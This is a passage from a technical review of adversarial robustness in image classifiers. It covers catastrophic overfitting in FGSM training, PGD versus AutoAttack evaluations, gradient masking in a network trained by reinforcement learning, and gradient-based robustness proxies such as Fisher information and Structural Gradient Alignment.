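| FGSM and gradient-norm penalty | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| FGSM and CURE | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At a budget of 8/255, penalising the gradient norm prevented the collapse about as well as the other two methods. At 16/255, its results had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs, while the other two methods were stable. A small gradient at the clean image is evidently not enough to reliably prevent the collapse at large budgets, where the gradient can change more within the allowed perturbation.

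GradAlign made training about three times slower. Networks trained with it had 44.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255. At 16/255, this was eight percentage points lower than their accuracy under PGD, so PGD was still not a reliable test at that perturbation size, even though GradAlign prevented the collapse.

### Explanations and remedies since 2025

Pan saved the network's weights every 25 to 100 batches and found that the drop in robustness takes about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions had fallen from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, which was a partial early sign of the drop. Images with small margins tended to fail first.

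Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which remained robust throughout the collapse, and evaluated networks with weights between this average and the collapsed weights. Along this path the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift. This describes the collapse well, but it doesn't explain why plain FGSM training drifts so consistently towards non-robust weights. The preference for the bent curve in the example above is one possible reason.

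Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images drops more than eight points below its best value. This works only if the average stays robust, so Pan combined it with penalties on the difference between clean and attacked logits. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, though only one of those four needed a reset. Resets did not rescue plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually lost robustness too.

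*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients that concentrate on a few pixel values. FGSM changes even pixel values with near-zero gradients by the full budget. The cosine between its perturbation and the gradient is ‖∇L‖₁/(√d‖∇L‖₂), which is 0.80 if the gradient entries look normally distributed and much lower if a few entries dominate. When the gradient is concentrated, FGSM therefore moves the input far in directions where the loss has little slope. The paper proposes taking the step under an Lp norm instead, which changes pixel values with small gradients less. Combined with a random start and a penalty on changes in the output, this step produced the reported CIFAR-10 gains without multi-step attacks. The same recipe with the FGSM step collapsed in one of three runs.

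*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features it used for several classes at once. This loss may be a consequence of the collapse rather than its cause.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares many of the proposed remedies under the same protocol. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for some of them and for two newer methods, NuAT and LIET. NuAT penalises differences between clean and attacked logits across a whole batch, and LIET removes label information during training.

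| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% |
| Lp step | 49.6% | 26.4% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because the protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on validation images. The best fast methods now match PGD training on these datasets, but a method that works on one dataset can fail on another, as NuAT does on CIFAR-100. Penalising nonlinearity does not always prevent failure either. ELLE, which penalises departures from a straight line between random points within the budget, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points.

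### What a gap between FGSM and PGD reveals about the gradient norm

When a large gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is due to curvature, the input-gradient norm at the clean image describes only the start of the path, and dividing the margin by this norm can greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary. The gap does not show whether the norm is large or small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 network, trained without adversarial examples, had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under twenty-step PGD at 4/255. Adversarial fine-tuning raised these accuracies to 61.0% and 56.9%.

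Curvature can also reverse the ranking of two networks when the attack gets stronger. Qin and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with a method that penalises γ and the predicted change in loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained network was more accurate under a weak attack of twenty sign steps (56.8% against 54.2%). The penalised network was more accurate under a stronger attack that targeted every wrong class (51.1% against 48.8%).

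A small gap is weaker evidence, because both attacks may have failed. During the collapse that Pan recorded, the network would have looked robust under both FGSM and three-step PGD. Another of Pan's collapsed networks had 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images, with a cosine of 0.85 between the FGSM and PGD directions. On the test set, its accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation images, which is hard to reconcile with a protocol that kept them out of training. Close agreement between the two directions and good accuracy under a short PGD run were therefore not enough to show that this network's gradients were reliable.

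## Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning that resist PGD but not AutoAttack

A network can resist hundreds of PGD steps without being robust. Zou and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by reinforcement learning, and it classified 55.8% of the test images correctly after 250 steps of PGD. With ordinary training, the same architecture classified only 5.0% correctly under the same attack. The two networks were almost equally weak under AutoAttack. Zou and colleagues also measured both networks' input gradients before and during PGD, so we can compare the predictions from each measurement with the networks' accuracy under attack.

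### Training on guesses

The ordinary network was trained for 100 epochs to minimise cross-entropy. In the reinforcement-learning version, each image is a one-step episode and the network's softmax output is the policy. Half the time, the training program samples a label from the policy. Otherwise, it picks one of the ten labels uniformly at random, so that training also tries labels to which the network assigns low probability. The reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The policy-gradient update then raises the log-probability of rewarded labels.

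With this reward, the method resembles ordinary cross-entropy training. The network is updated only when its guess is correct, and the gradient is then exactly the cross-entropy gradient for that image. If the network gives the true class a probability of p, the guess is correct with probability 0.05 + 0.5p, so the average update is the cross-entropy update multiplied by that factor. Images with p near 1 therefore get up to eleven times the weight of images with p near 0.

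Zou and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 2,000 epochs, which took about 300 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 20 minutes for ordinary training. They also lowered the learning rate for the last 20 epochs of ordinary training but describe a constant rate for reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference in gradients to the randomness of the guesses the network makes during reinforcement learning. Because they trained every cross-entropy network for only 100 epochs, the experiment can't separate the effect of that randomness from the effect of training twenty times as long.

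### Accuracy by attack and budget

| Attack | Budget | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, 250 steps of 0.3 | L2, 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | L-infinity, 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| APGD-CE | 7.0, norm not stated | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 7.0, norm not stated | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Examples made on the cross-entropy network | L2, 7.0 | 5.8% | 8.3% |

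APGD-CE is AutoAttack's version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss. The paper gives AutoAttack's budget as 7.0 without stating the norm, but the results look consistent with an L-infinity budget slightly below 8/255, perhaps 7/255. Zou and colleagues also describe Square Attack as searching an L-infinity box, so we shouldn't compare the AutoAttack rows with the L2 rows as if the budgets were equal.

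Melis, Scionis and colleagues explain in *Less is more?* that standard AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. The accuracies that Zou and colleagues list for the four attacks never rise from one to the next, so the 11.6% and 12.0% in the Square Attack row are probably the accuracies after all four attacks rather than after Square Attack alone.

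If so, Square Attack lowered each network's accuracy by about two more percentage points after the gradient-based attacks. Melis and colleagues found that it added almost nothing on three adversarially trained models and about ten points on a model known to mask its gradients. By this test, AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks are no less reliable on the reinforcement-learned network than on the ordinary one.

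The large advantage had already disappeared under PGD with an L-infinity budget. Zou and colleagues attribute AutoAttack's success to its adaptive search, which they say finds harmful directions when gradients are unreliable, but this ordinary PGD attack, which uses fixed sign steps, was almost as effective. PGD's failure under the L2 budget needs explaining.

### Errors inside the L2 budget

The paper's own L-infinity results prove that L2 PGD missed most of the harmful perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes each value by at most 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. An L2 budget of 2.0 therefore allows every perturbation that the L-infinity attack found at 8/255. In every row of the table, the L-infinity box fits inside the L2 ball, so accuracy under a perfect L2 attack could not exceed the reported accuracy under the L-infinity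 attack.

| L2 budget | L-infinity box inside it | Cross-entropy: L2 PGD | Cross-entropy: L-infinity PGD | Reinforcement: L2 PGD | Reinforcement: L-infinity PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/255 | 53.9% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| 1.0 | 4/255 | 25.4% | 47.9% | 70.1% | 49.3% |
| 2.0 | 8/255 | 17.6% | 13.4% | 69.1% | 15.8% |
| 3.5 | 16/255 | 14.3% | 0.3% | 65.5% | 4.2% |

At an L2 budget of 2.0, PGD overstated the reinforcement-learned network's accuracy by at least 53 points. At 3.5, it also overstated the ordinary network's accuracy, by at least 14 points. The transferred examples support the same conclusion and don't require a comparison between norms. At the L2 budget of 7.0, they reduced the reinforcement-learned network's accuracy to 8.3%, so harmful perturbations existed for nearly all the images that survived the direct attack.

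Perturbations made on the reinforcement-learned network were poor attacks on any target. They left that network with 48.8% accuracy and the ordinary one with 48.5%. (The first figure comes from the same kind of attack that gave 55.8% in the main results, so differences of several points between such runs mean little.)

This failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Under the same L2 attack, a ResNet-18 that Zou and colleagues trained with cross-entropy kept 46.1% accuracy, and one that started from pretrained weights kept 67.6%. They suggest that residual networks learn smoother functions, but the simplest explanation is that the L2 attack often failed on these networks too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured 0.0% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255, a box that fits easily inside an L2 ball of radius 7.0. Adversarial training also appeared to lower the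 ResNet-18's accuracy under the L2 attack, from 46.1% to 28.5%.

### Why the attack may have failed

According to Zou and colleagues, PGD fails because the gradient keeps changing direction and is small, which together stop the attack. The change of direction is a plausible cause. If successive steps had a cosine of −0.2 and steps further apart were unrelated, 250 steps of 0.3 would have a total length of 75 but end only about 3.7 from the start. A distance of 3.7 is still more than twice the 1.74 within which the L-infinity attack broke most images, so PGD would have moved far enough, but in an unhelpful direction.

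Gradient size is a weaker explanation because L2 PGD divides each gradient by its length and L-infinity PGD keeps only the signs, so neither takes shorter steps when the gradient is small. Using signs also does not remove the instability. If the gradient entries are approximately normally distributed, two gradients with a cosine of −0.2 have sign vectors with a cosine of about −0.13.

Zou and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much L2 PGD can raise the loss J in τ steps of size α:

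J(x_τ) − J(x₀) ≤ α Σ‖g_t‖₂ + ½Kα²τ,

where g_t is the gradient at step t and K limits how fast the gradient can change. The gradient norm stayed at about 0.1 along the attack on the reinforcement-learned network, so the first term alone allows a rise of 0.3 × 250 × 0.1 = 7.5. With ten classes, any loss above log 10, or about 2.3, guarantees a wrong label. The theorem is correct, but it does not rule out a successful attack on this network. A gradient that turns sharply within a short step also needs a larger K, which loosens the limit further.

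Some of the failure may come from the CleverHans attack library, which Zou and colleagues used to run PGD. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the library's PGD returns the last image it reaches, even if that image is classified correctly and an earlier one was not. An attack that keeps changing direction is especially likely to cross the decision boundary and come back. But the same flaw would affect L-infinity PGD, where the two networks scored almost the same.

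For L2 steps, the copy of the CleverHans code published as IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* divides the gradient by its norm or by 10⁻⁶, whichever is larger. If the norm is 10⁻⁹, an L2 step is therefore a thousand times too short, while a sign step keeps its full size unless the gradient is exactly zero. Very confident classifiers have such small loss gradients, so shortened steps would also explain the high scores of the ordinary ResNets, which classified over 99.9% of their training images correctly.

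Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. The reinforcement-learned network's predictions were less confident on average under attack, as measured by entropy, which is evidence against the explanation. Counting the images with gradient norms below 10⁻⁶ would show whether the safeguard mattered.

### How AutoAttack handles unstable directions

APGD-CE follows the same cross-entropy gradient as PGD but adjusts its step size as it runs. As Croce and Hein describe it, the attack starts with a step of twice the budget and adds a quarter of the previous move to each new one. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, then continues from the best image found so far. It can do this up to eight times in 100 iterations. An attack that keeps overshooting will therefore shorten its steps enough for the gradient to remain useful, and it keeps any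 adversarial image it has already found.

APGD may still overestimate robustness when the gradient is more erratic. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. Small changes to the input alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 67% under the original PGD test, 35% under APGD-CE and 28% under APGD with a loss based on logit differences. It fell to 9% when they averaged the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the image, ran more steps and kept the most harmful perturbation found. The original attack had found and then discarded a harmful perturbation for 23% of the images.

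Pintor and colleagues offer six checks for such failures, most of which use the record of an attack run. The checks look for:

- a gradient that is zero or unavailable;
- a loss that varies by at least 10% on average within a tiny neighbourhood of the image;
- an earlier success that the attack did not return;
- a loss that is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps;
- an example that fools a substitute model but not the target;
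- an attack that fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

None of these checks flagged a problem for an ordinary network with 0% accuracy or for an adversarially trained one with 48%. An evaluator can use them to detect that an attack needs fixing, but not to measure how robust the network is. Similar checks on Zou and colleagues' L2 runs would show how many images had crossed the boundary before the final step.

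### What the gradient measurements predicted

Zou and colleagues use five indicators. Three describe the network before an attack:

- **Average gradient norm** is the mean L2 norm of the loss gradient at clean images.
- **Input-gradient variance** measures how much the gradient varies when Gaussian noise is added to the image, including changes in its size.
- **Directional variance** scales each noisy gradient to length one and averages 1 − cos(gradient, mean direction), so only direction counts.

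The other two follow the attack, recording the cosine between successive PGD gradients and the gradient norm at each step.

| Indicator | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient norm, clean images | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Input-gradient variance under noise | higher | lower |
| Directional variance under noise | lower | higher |
| Cosine between successive PGD gradients | about 0.8 | about −0.2 |
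| Gradient norm during PGD | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the average gradient norm, the simplest form of the proxy, by only 10%. If the margins are similar, the first-order formula predicts slightly better robustness. This is consistent with the small gains under strong attacks, which were 1.3 points under APGD-CE and 0.4 points under the full AutoAttack. The 51-point gain under L2 PGD is much larger than the change in the norm would suggest, and the results under the stronger attacks justify doubting it.

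One could predict from the unstable gradient directions that a particular optimiser would have trouble, but not whether a better search would succeed. Jiang and Chen found that even ordinary networks' gradients can change direction sharply under faint noise, so instability doesn't imply robustness.

The gradient norm during PGD is harder to interpret. The loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so it tends to stay small while an attack is failing, and part of the gap between 0.6 and 0.1 may only reflect whether the attack succeeded. Both values are below the clean averages, although a loss gradient normally grows as the attack approaches a wrong label. The clean and PGD measurements may use different images or units.

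The agreement between the norm and AutoAttack rests on a single comparison of two networks, which an uninformative proxy would rank correctly half the time. If AutoAttack used all 10,000 test images, the final gap of 0.4 points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5, even before counting differences between training runs. Under APGD-CE, the reinforcement-learned network did slightly worse than the ordinary one on CIFAR-100 (4.2% against 4.8%) and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet (5.0% against 5.6%). The paper reports average gradient norms only for CIFAR-10, so we can't tell whether they would have predicted this reversal.

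A useful test would be to train many networks of each kind, vary the number of epochs separately from the training method, and divide each margin by the norm of its gradient.

### Adding adversarial training

Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes harmful perturbations harder to find but does not remove them. They therefore combined it with adversarial training, using FGSM examples with a budget of 3/255 and a growing penalty on the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. For comparison, they trained a cross-entropy network with the same adversarial procedure.

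| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy, adversarial | Reinforcement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD, 7.0 | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| L-infinity PGD, 8/255 | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| APGD-CE | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| All of AutoAttack | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Examples made on the ordinary network, L2, 7.0 | 9.5% | 30.9% |

Here the advantage holds under the stronger attacks. Adding adversarial training lowered the reinforcement-learned network's L2 PGD score from 55.8% to 48.6% but raised its APGD-CE accuracy from 16.7% to 36.3%. Judged by L2 PGD alone, adversarial training would have seemed to make the network less robust.

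The paper describes the result as two layers of defence, in which reinforcement learning disrupts the gradients and adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images. But neither transferred examples nor Square Attack uses the target network's gradients, so disrupted gradients cannot explain the gain against transferred examples. The combined training must also have changed the classifier's decisions, perhaps because of the random guesses or because it lasted much longer.

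The gain is smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained cross-entropy network was more accurate than the reinforcement learning network under APGD-CE (19.0% against 18.0%) but less accurate under the full AutoAttack (14.0% against 15.1%). On ImageNet-100, reinforcement learning raised AutoAttack accuracy from 8.1% to 8.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 58.0% to 45.9%. Even the best CIFAR-10 result is well below the 44.0% that Croce and Hein measured for the network from Mądry's group, whose training used PGD with a larger budget.

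### Counting the steps until an image fails

Durgule also recorded complete PGD runs, but on networks whose gradients gave the attack useful directions. The networks have two convolutional layers and classify images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One network was trained on clean images, and the other two on an equal mix of clean images and 20-step PGD examples, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 for one and 0.2 for the other.

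| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule tracked the loss for 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network. On the two adversarially trained networks, the average loss after 20 steps was 0.388 and 0.440, and the areas under the loss curves differed by about 14%. Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness, citing the 60-point gap in accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

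However, the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two accuracies differ by only 2.3 points. The curves reflected robustness fairly well at that budget, but they did not predict accuracy at a budget of 0.2. The gradient at a clean image has the same limitation.

The cosines between successive gradients did differ. As in Zou and colleagues' experiment, the network whose gradients were less stable at the first step kept more accuracy under PGD. But Durgule's network had trained on PGD examples with the wider budget, so its higher accuracy probably reflects real robustness, whereas Zou and colleagues' network was fragile and kept its accuracy only because the attack failed. A low cosine can occur in either case, so a stronger attack is needed to distinguish them.

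Durgule found that the number of steps until the first wrong label separated the networks best. The clean-trained network usually failed at the first step. The network trained with a budget of 0.1 failed at widely varying steps, and the one trained with 0.2 labelled a large share of pictures correctly through all 20 steps.

On a two-class linear classifier, starting from the clean picture, each step of size α lowers the margin m by α‖g‖₁, so the label changes after about m/(α‖g‖₁) steps. The count therefore roughly measures the ratio of margin to gradient norm. With Durgule's steps of a quarter of the budget, every failure on a linear classifier would happen within eight steps, so later failures are evidence that the gradient changed during the attack.

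Counting steps requires running the attack, so it isn't a quick substitute for measuring accuracy. The share of pictures that never fail is the adversarial accuracy for that run. The accuracies in the table imply that, at a budget of 0.1, about 85% of correctly classified pictures survived on one adversarially trained network and 89% on the other. The gap is much larger at 0.2, where the shares are 10% and 81%.

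The study covers one dataset and one small architecture, and it did not use AutoAttack. Recording the first failure would still be useful in tests like Zou and colleagues', because a picture would then count as broken even if PGD later moved it back to the correct side of the boundary.

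## Ranking published models by gradient scores

A fair test of a proxy needs more than two networks. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores four architectures by how fast their output probabilities change with the input. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* scores 38 published models by how well their gradients line up with image edges.

### How fast the output probabilities change

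Zhang and colleagues measure a change in the output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If a perturbation δ changes the class probabilities from p to q, the divergence is

KL = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), with the sum over the classes k.

For a small δ it is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Σ pₖ ∇log pₖ (∇log pₖ)ᵀ.

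F is the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column for each pixel value. To derive the formula, we expand log qₖ around the clean picture to second order in δ. The first-order terms, weighted by pₖ, sum to the gradient of Σ pₖ, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. In the second-order terms, the second derivatives of the pₖ sum to zero for the same reason, leaving only F.

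Each ∇log pₖ is the loss gradient for label k with its sign reversed. F therefore combines the loss gradients for all the labels, weighted by the probabilities the network assigns them, and computing it doesn't require the true label.

### Random noise and the worst direction

The eigenvalues of F give the strength of the response along a set of perpendicular directions, and the trace of F is their sum. If the noise has mean zero and the same variance σ² in each of d independent pixel values, the average of δᵀFδ is σ² times the trace, so the average divergence is

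½σ² tr(F).

An attacker with an L2 budget r does best to move along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ. The divergence is then

½r²λ.

To compare the two perturbations fairly, we give them the same length by setting r² = dσ². The worst case is then dλ/tr(F) times the average under noise.

This factor has a lower limit that depends only on the number of inputs and classes. With ten classes, F is built from ten gradient vectors whose weighted sum is zero, so they span at most nine dimensions. F therefore has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, none larger than λ, and its trace is at most 9λ. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, the factor is at least 3,072/9, or about 341. It reaches 3,072 if F has only one non-zero eigenvalue, as it must with two classes. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 1,000 classes, the lower limit is 150,528/999, or about 151.

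Since the divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's length, a factor of 341 means that noise must be about 18 times the length of the worst perturbation to have the same average effect. This holds for any differentiable softmax classifier, however it was trained, if the perturbation is small enough for the quadratic formula to apply. A large gap between the effects of noise and attack therefore does not show that a network is unusual.

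Zhang and colleagues use λ as their measure of robustness. In an appendix, they also use λ where the formula for Gaussian noise should have the trace. With ten classes, this can understate the average divergence by up to a factor of nine. λ describes the worst case only under an L2 budget. Under an L-infinity budget, the worst case for a two-class network depends on the L1 norm of the gradient, as in the linear example.

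Zhang and colleagues describe the error of the quadratic formula as negligible because it was less than 0.1% of λ on four CIFAR-10 networks. The divergence that the formula predicts is a more relevant comparison, because it also includes the square of the small perturbation and is therefore much smaller than λ. For ResNet-18, λ averaged 0.77 and the error averaged 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ in an L-infinity box of 8/255. Uniform noise in that box gives a predicted divergence between 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻³. If they used such noise, the error was about as large as the predicted divergence.

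### High confidence and distance to the boundary

F becomes small when the network is very confident. Zhang and colleagues take this as a strength of their measure and argue that high confidence marks a stable and robust region. We can test that with two classes, where

λ = p(1 − p)‖g‖₂²,

with p the probability of the predicted class and g the margin gradient. For a linear classifier, whose distance to the decision boundary is D = m/‖g‖₂, this becomes

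λ = m²p(1 − p)/D².

In the table, the distance D stays fixed and only the margin changes, as happens when we multiply all the logits by a constant.

| Margin | Probability of the predicted class | λ × D² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.059 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.0000008 |

The five classifiers are equally robust, yet λ varies by a factor of about 500,000. It also doesn't fall steadily with confidence, since the barely confident classifier in the first row has a smaller λ than the one in the second. Zhang and colleagues' argument works if the slope stays the same, because a larger margin then puts the boundary further away, but it fails if the confidence comes from larger logits, as it did in defensive distillation.

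### Four architectures on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues report the average of λ over images and the average of 1/λ. They compared both with the success rates of 20-step PGD at 8/255 and a 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack, using 500 images and networks trained on Carlini–Wagner examples. The CLEVER column gives the largest gradient norm among 100 sampled points, without dividing the margin by it as the actual CLEVER score does.

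| Network | Average λ | Average 1/λ | CLEVER gradient | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 5.2 | 2.93 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 125 | 1.99 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 77 | 1.35 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 1.11 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

Average λ ranks the networks in the same order as the CLEVER gradient, so on these networks it adds nothing to the ranking by gradient size. It matches the Carlini–Wagner attack's ordering on five of the six pairs of networks and PGD's on four. The average of 1/λ matches Carlini–Wagner on all six pairs and PGD on five. Every measure ranks VGG-16 first, so each of these counts includes the three pairs that contain VGG-16.

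The average of 1/λ performs better than the average λ but is less stable. For VGG-16, it is almost 9,000 times as large as one divided by the average λ, so images with a tiny λ must dominate it. The table above suggests that many of these may simply be images that the model classifies very confidently. In another table, what appears to be the same kind of ResNet-18 has a slightly worse average λ (0.82 instead of 0.77) but a much better average 1/λ (186 instead of 125).

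A measure of intrinsic robustness should also apply to attacks that the training did not include, but Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had trained against a different attack. Training on Carlini–Wagner examples lowered a ResNet-18's average λ by 66% and that attack's success rate by 68%, but lowered PGD's success rate by only 13%, to 87%. The Carlini–Wagner figures are weak evidence because the attack ran for only 20 steps with a fixed trade-off between success and perturbation size.

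The paper also ranks the architectures without measuring any trained network. For each one, Zhang and colleagues bound the slope of the logits by combining the largest amplification of each layer. From these bounds, they conclude that DenseNet-121 should be the least robust, followed by VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. They call the experiments largely consistent with this order, but it matches the Carlini–Wagner results on three of the six pairs of architectures, which is what guessing would achieve on average, and the PGD results on two.

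The formulas don't clearly support that order either. VGG-16's bound is the product of its layers' amplifications. The other three models have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and so add 1 to each factor. If every layer had an amplification of exactly 1, the bound would be 1 for VGG-16, 2,048 for ResNet-18, about 10⁸ for ViT-B/16 and about 10¹⁷ for DenseNet-121. VGG-16 would have the smallest bound, so it should be the most robust, as it was in the experiments. But bounds this loose are a poor basis for predictions, and the weights of real networks could change the order.

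The value of λ depends heavily on the task. A ResNet-18 had an average λ of 5.95 on chest X-rays, compared with 1.11 for ImageNet, although the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 37% of the X-rays and 95% of the ImageNet pictures. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the data as a limitation.

The measure also loses the main advantage of a gradient proxy, which is speed, because it needs a gradient for every class. On a ResNet-18 with 100 classes, it took 3.2 times as long as 20-step PGD. A version that uses only the network's outputs was faster, but on CIFAR-100 it returned 0.0032 where the full calculation gave 0.73, because the random directions it tries are almost perpendicular to the worst one.

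### Dividing the margin by the gradient norm

A score that divides the margin by the gradient norm avoids the problem with logit scale. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, call this ratio the linearised robustness:

min over j of (zᵢ − zⱼ)/‖∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ‖₂,

where i is the predicted class and j runs over all the others. It is the distance to the nearest boundary that we worked out for a linear classifier, with the predicted class in place of the true one, so it works on unlabelled pictures. On a network made of flat pieces, it is exact if the piece around the picture extends as far as the boundary. Etmann and colleagues note that this condition usually fails in practice.

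The ratio was nevertheless a good estimate in their experiments. They trained 16 MNIST networks and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each time with different strengths of a penalty on the loss gradient. On 1,000 pictures from each dataset, the linearised robustness correlated closely with the distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack found. The gradient penalty makes this correlation more likely, because it tends to make a network more linear.

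Etmann and colleagues wanted to explain why the gradients of robust networks look more like the input image. In a linear classifier with no constant term, the margin is g · x, where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the image x. The distance to the boundary is therefore |g · x|/‖g‖₂. They call this quantity the alignment, and it is large when the gradient and the image point in similar directions. The margin also equals g · x in ReLU networks without constant terms. On ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance to the boundary also had a larger median alignment, but there was no visible correlation for individual images. Alignment may therefore help to compare networks, even though it can't be used to identify which images are safe.

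### From a gradient to an edge map

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* develops this idea into a score called Structural Gradient Alignment. It compares the positions of edges in the picture with the positions of edges in the gradient, in five steps:

1. Take the class that the network predicts as the label and compute the loss gradient with one backward pass.
2. Replace each gradient entry by its sign, or by zero if it is small, and draw the result as a greyscale image in which negative entries are black, zeros grey and positive entries white.
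3. Convert the picture to greyscale and smooth both images, for instance by halving the resolution and then restoring it.
4. Mark the pixels where the brightness changes most sharply, for instance the top 5%, as edges.
5. Measure how well the two edge maps match, and average over the pictures.

One way to measure the match is to divide twice the number of shared edge pixels by the total number of edge pixels in the two maps. A 224 × 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so the top 5% is about 2,500. Two unrelated maps would share about 125 edge pixels by chance and score 0.05, while maps that share 1,000 would score 0.4.

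Keeping only the signs of the loss gradient's entries usually removes the factor 1 − p that distorts the gradient's norm. The factor can still affect the result under settings that zero entries below a fixed absolute size, or when very large logits make the whole gradient round to zero.

The smoothing, thresholds and measure of similarity can be combined in 4,608 ways. In the main version, the evaluator scores the models under comparison with every combination and keeps the one that spreads the scores furthest apart. The evaluator doesn't need to know how robust any of the models are to do this.

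### Agreement with PGD

The tests cover four pools of models. Two contain ImageNet classifiers, 13 for L2 attacks and 14 for L-infinity attacks. The third contains seven CLIP-style models, which classify a picture by matching it to text. The fourth contains five versions of LLaVA, a chat model that answers questions about pictures, each with a different image encoder. In each run, every model received the same ten unlabelled pictures, drawn at random from a collection of either faces or places. There were 100 runs for each collection.

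The reference order ranks the models by their robustness to 50-step PGD, with a budget of 2 in L2 or 8/255 in L-infinity, on images that every model in the pool classified correctly. Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that a score puts in the same order as the reference. Perfect agreement is 1, and a random ordering averages 0.5. The table averages the results for faces and places.

| Score | L2 classifiers | L-infinity classifiers | CLIP-style models | LLaVA versions |
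|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural Gradient Alignment | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| CLEVER | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Linearised robustness | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| FGSM accuracy | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Structural Gradient Alignment, gradient positions shuffled | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Structural Gradient Alignment averaged 0.84 over the eight combinations of model pool and image dataset, and using a single image gave 0.78. On the six combinations that involve classification, it averaged 0.87, compared with 0.81 for CLEVER and 0.79 for linearised robustness.

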